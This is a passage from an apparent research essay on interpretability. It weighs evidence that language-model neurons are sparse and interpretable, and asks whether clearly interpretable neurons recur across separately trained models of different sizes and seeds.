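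Other results support the use of neurons but do not settle how clear they are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions based on neurons need no more parts than those based on autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92% of activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. For each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. An explanation of a single prediction may therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is clear.

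None of these measurements shows that a clear neuron in one model recurs in another. Cammarata's 90% is a count within one model. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to another layer of the same network. They also compared fine-tuned models with the originals and found that fine-tuning reuses existing neurons, but a fine-tuned copy is not an independent training run.

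Cammarata's InceptionV1 experiments come closer, because they include separately trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons were clear at every size, but the categories they responded to differed. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. Both networks would have neurons for cars, but the general neuron would match any one of the specific neurons only weakly.

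Neurons that are easy to interpret could also differ between runs of the same size. Qwen3-32B has a neuron for the *Titanic*, which also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another run might have one neuron for shipwrecks and another for ocean liners, with the *Titanic* activating both. Each could be described in a few words, but neither would closely match the original neuron.

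The GPT-2 study found that recurring neurons are usually clear, which does not imply that clear neurons usually recur. Its figure of 1% to 4% comes from older models, in which researchers could interpret few neurons with the tools of the time, so it may not apply to current ones. A direct test would train a modern architecture with several seeds, describe the neurons in one run, and look in the others for single neurons or small groups that do the same job. Training several models the size of Qwen3-32B would be expensive, but a first attempt could use the existing PolyPythias runs, which are of small models.
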